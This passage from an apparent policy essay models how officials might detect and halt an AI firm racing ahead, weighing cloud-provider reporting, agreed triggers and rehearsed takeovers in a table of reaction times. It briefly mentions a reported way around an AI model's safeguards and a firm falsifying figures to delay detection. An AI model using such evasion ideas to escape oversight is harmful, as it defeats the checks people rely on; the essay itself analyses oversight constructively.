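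Moderate controls may also help officials judge a founder's intentions. Yoder, in *Hedging for Better Bets*, models a declining state that cannot tell whether a rising one is friendly. A hostile rising state has a strong reason to pretend to be friendly if cooperation earns it complete freedom. Limited containment reduces that reward, so cooperation becomes better evidence of friendly intentions. Similarly, Beijing would learn more from a founder's cooperation if inspections continued no matter how loyal he seemed.

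Officials would need a source of information besides the firm. The Cairo Review says that Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted American officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Chinese cloud companies could be required to report large shifts of computing from customer services to internal research.

The table below estimates how much time these measures might save. The middle case assumes that reporting removes the three months of secrecy, an agreed trigger removes the month needed to convince officials, and a rehearsed plan shortens the decision to a week and the halt to two days.

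| Approach | Low | Middle | High | Pairings in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early controls | 1.1 | 5.9 | 17 | 5 of 9 |
| Reporting duty | 1.1 | 2.9 | 11 | 6 of 9 |
| Reporting duty, agreed trigger and rehearsed takeover | 1.1 | 1.3 | 8 | 7 of 9 |

*Reaction times in months, using existing powers to halt the firm. In the high case, the full combination allows six months for detection and one month each for deciding and acting.*

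The full combination gains two-ninths over having no early controls, the same as in the first comparison, and would probably cost much less than putting officials in charge of research. Most of the gain depends on honest reports and on leaders who act when warned. If a firm delayed detection for six months by falsifying its figures, the state would still need eight months to halt it. To stop a firm that needed only two months, officials would have to limit its computing power before it began to accelerate.
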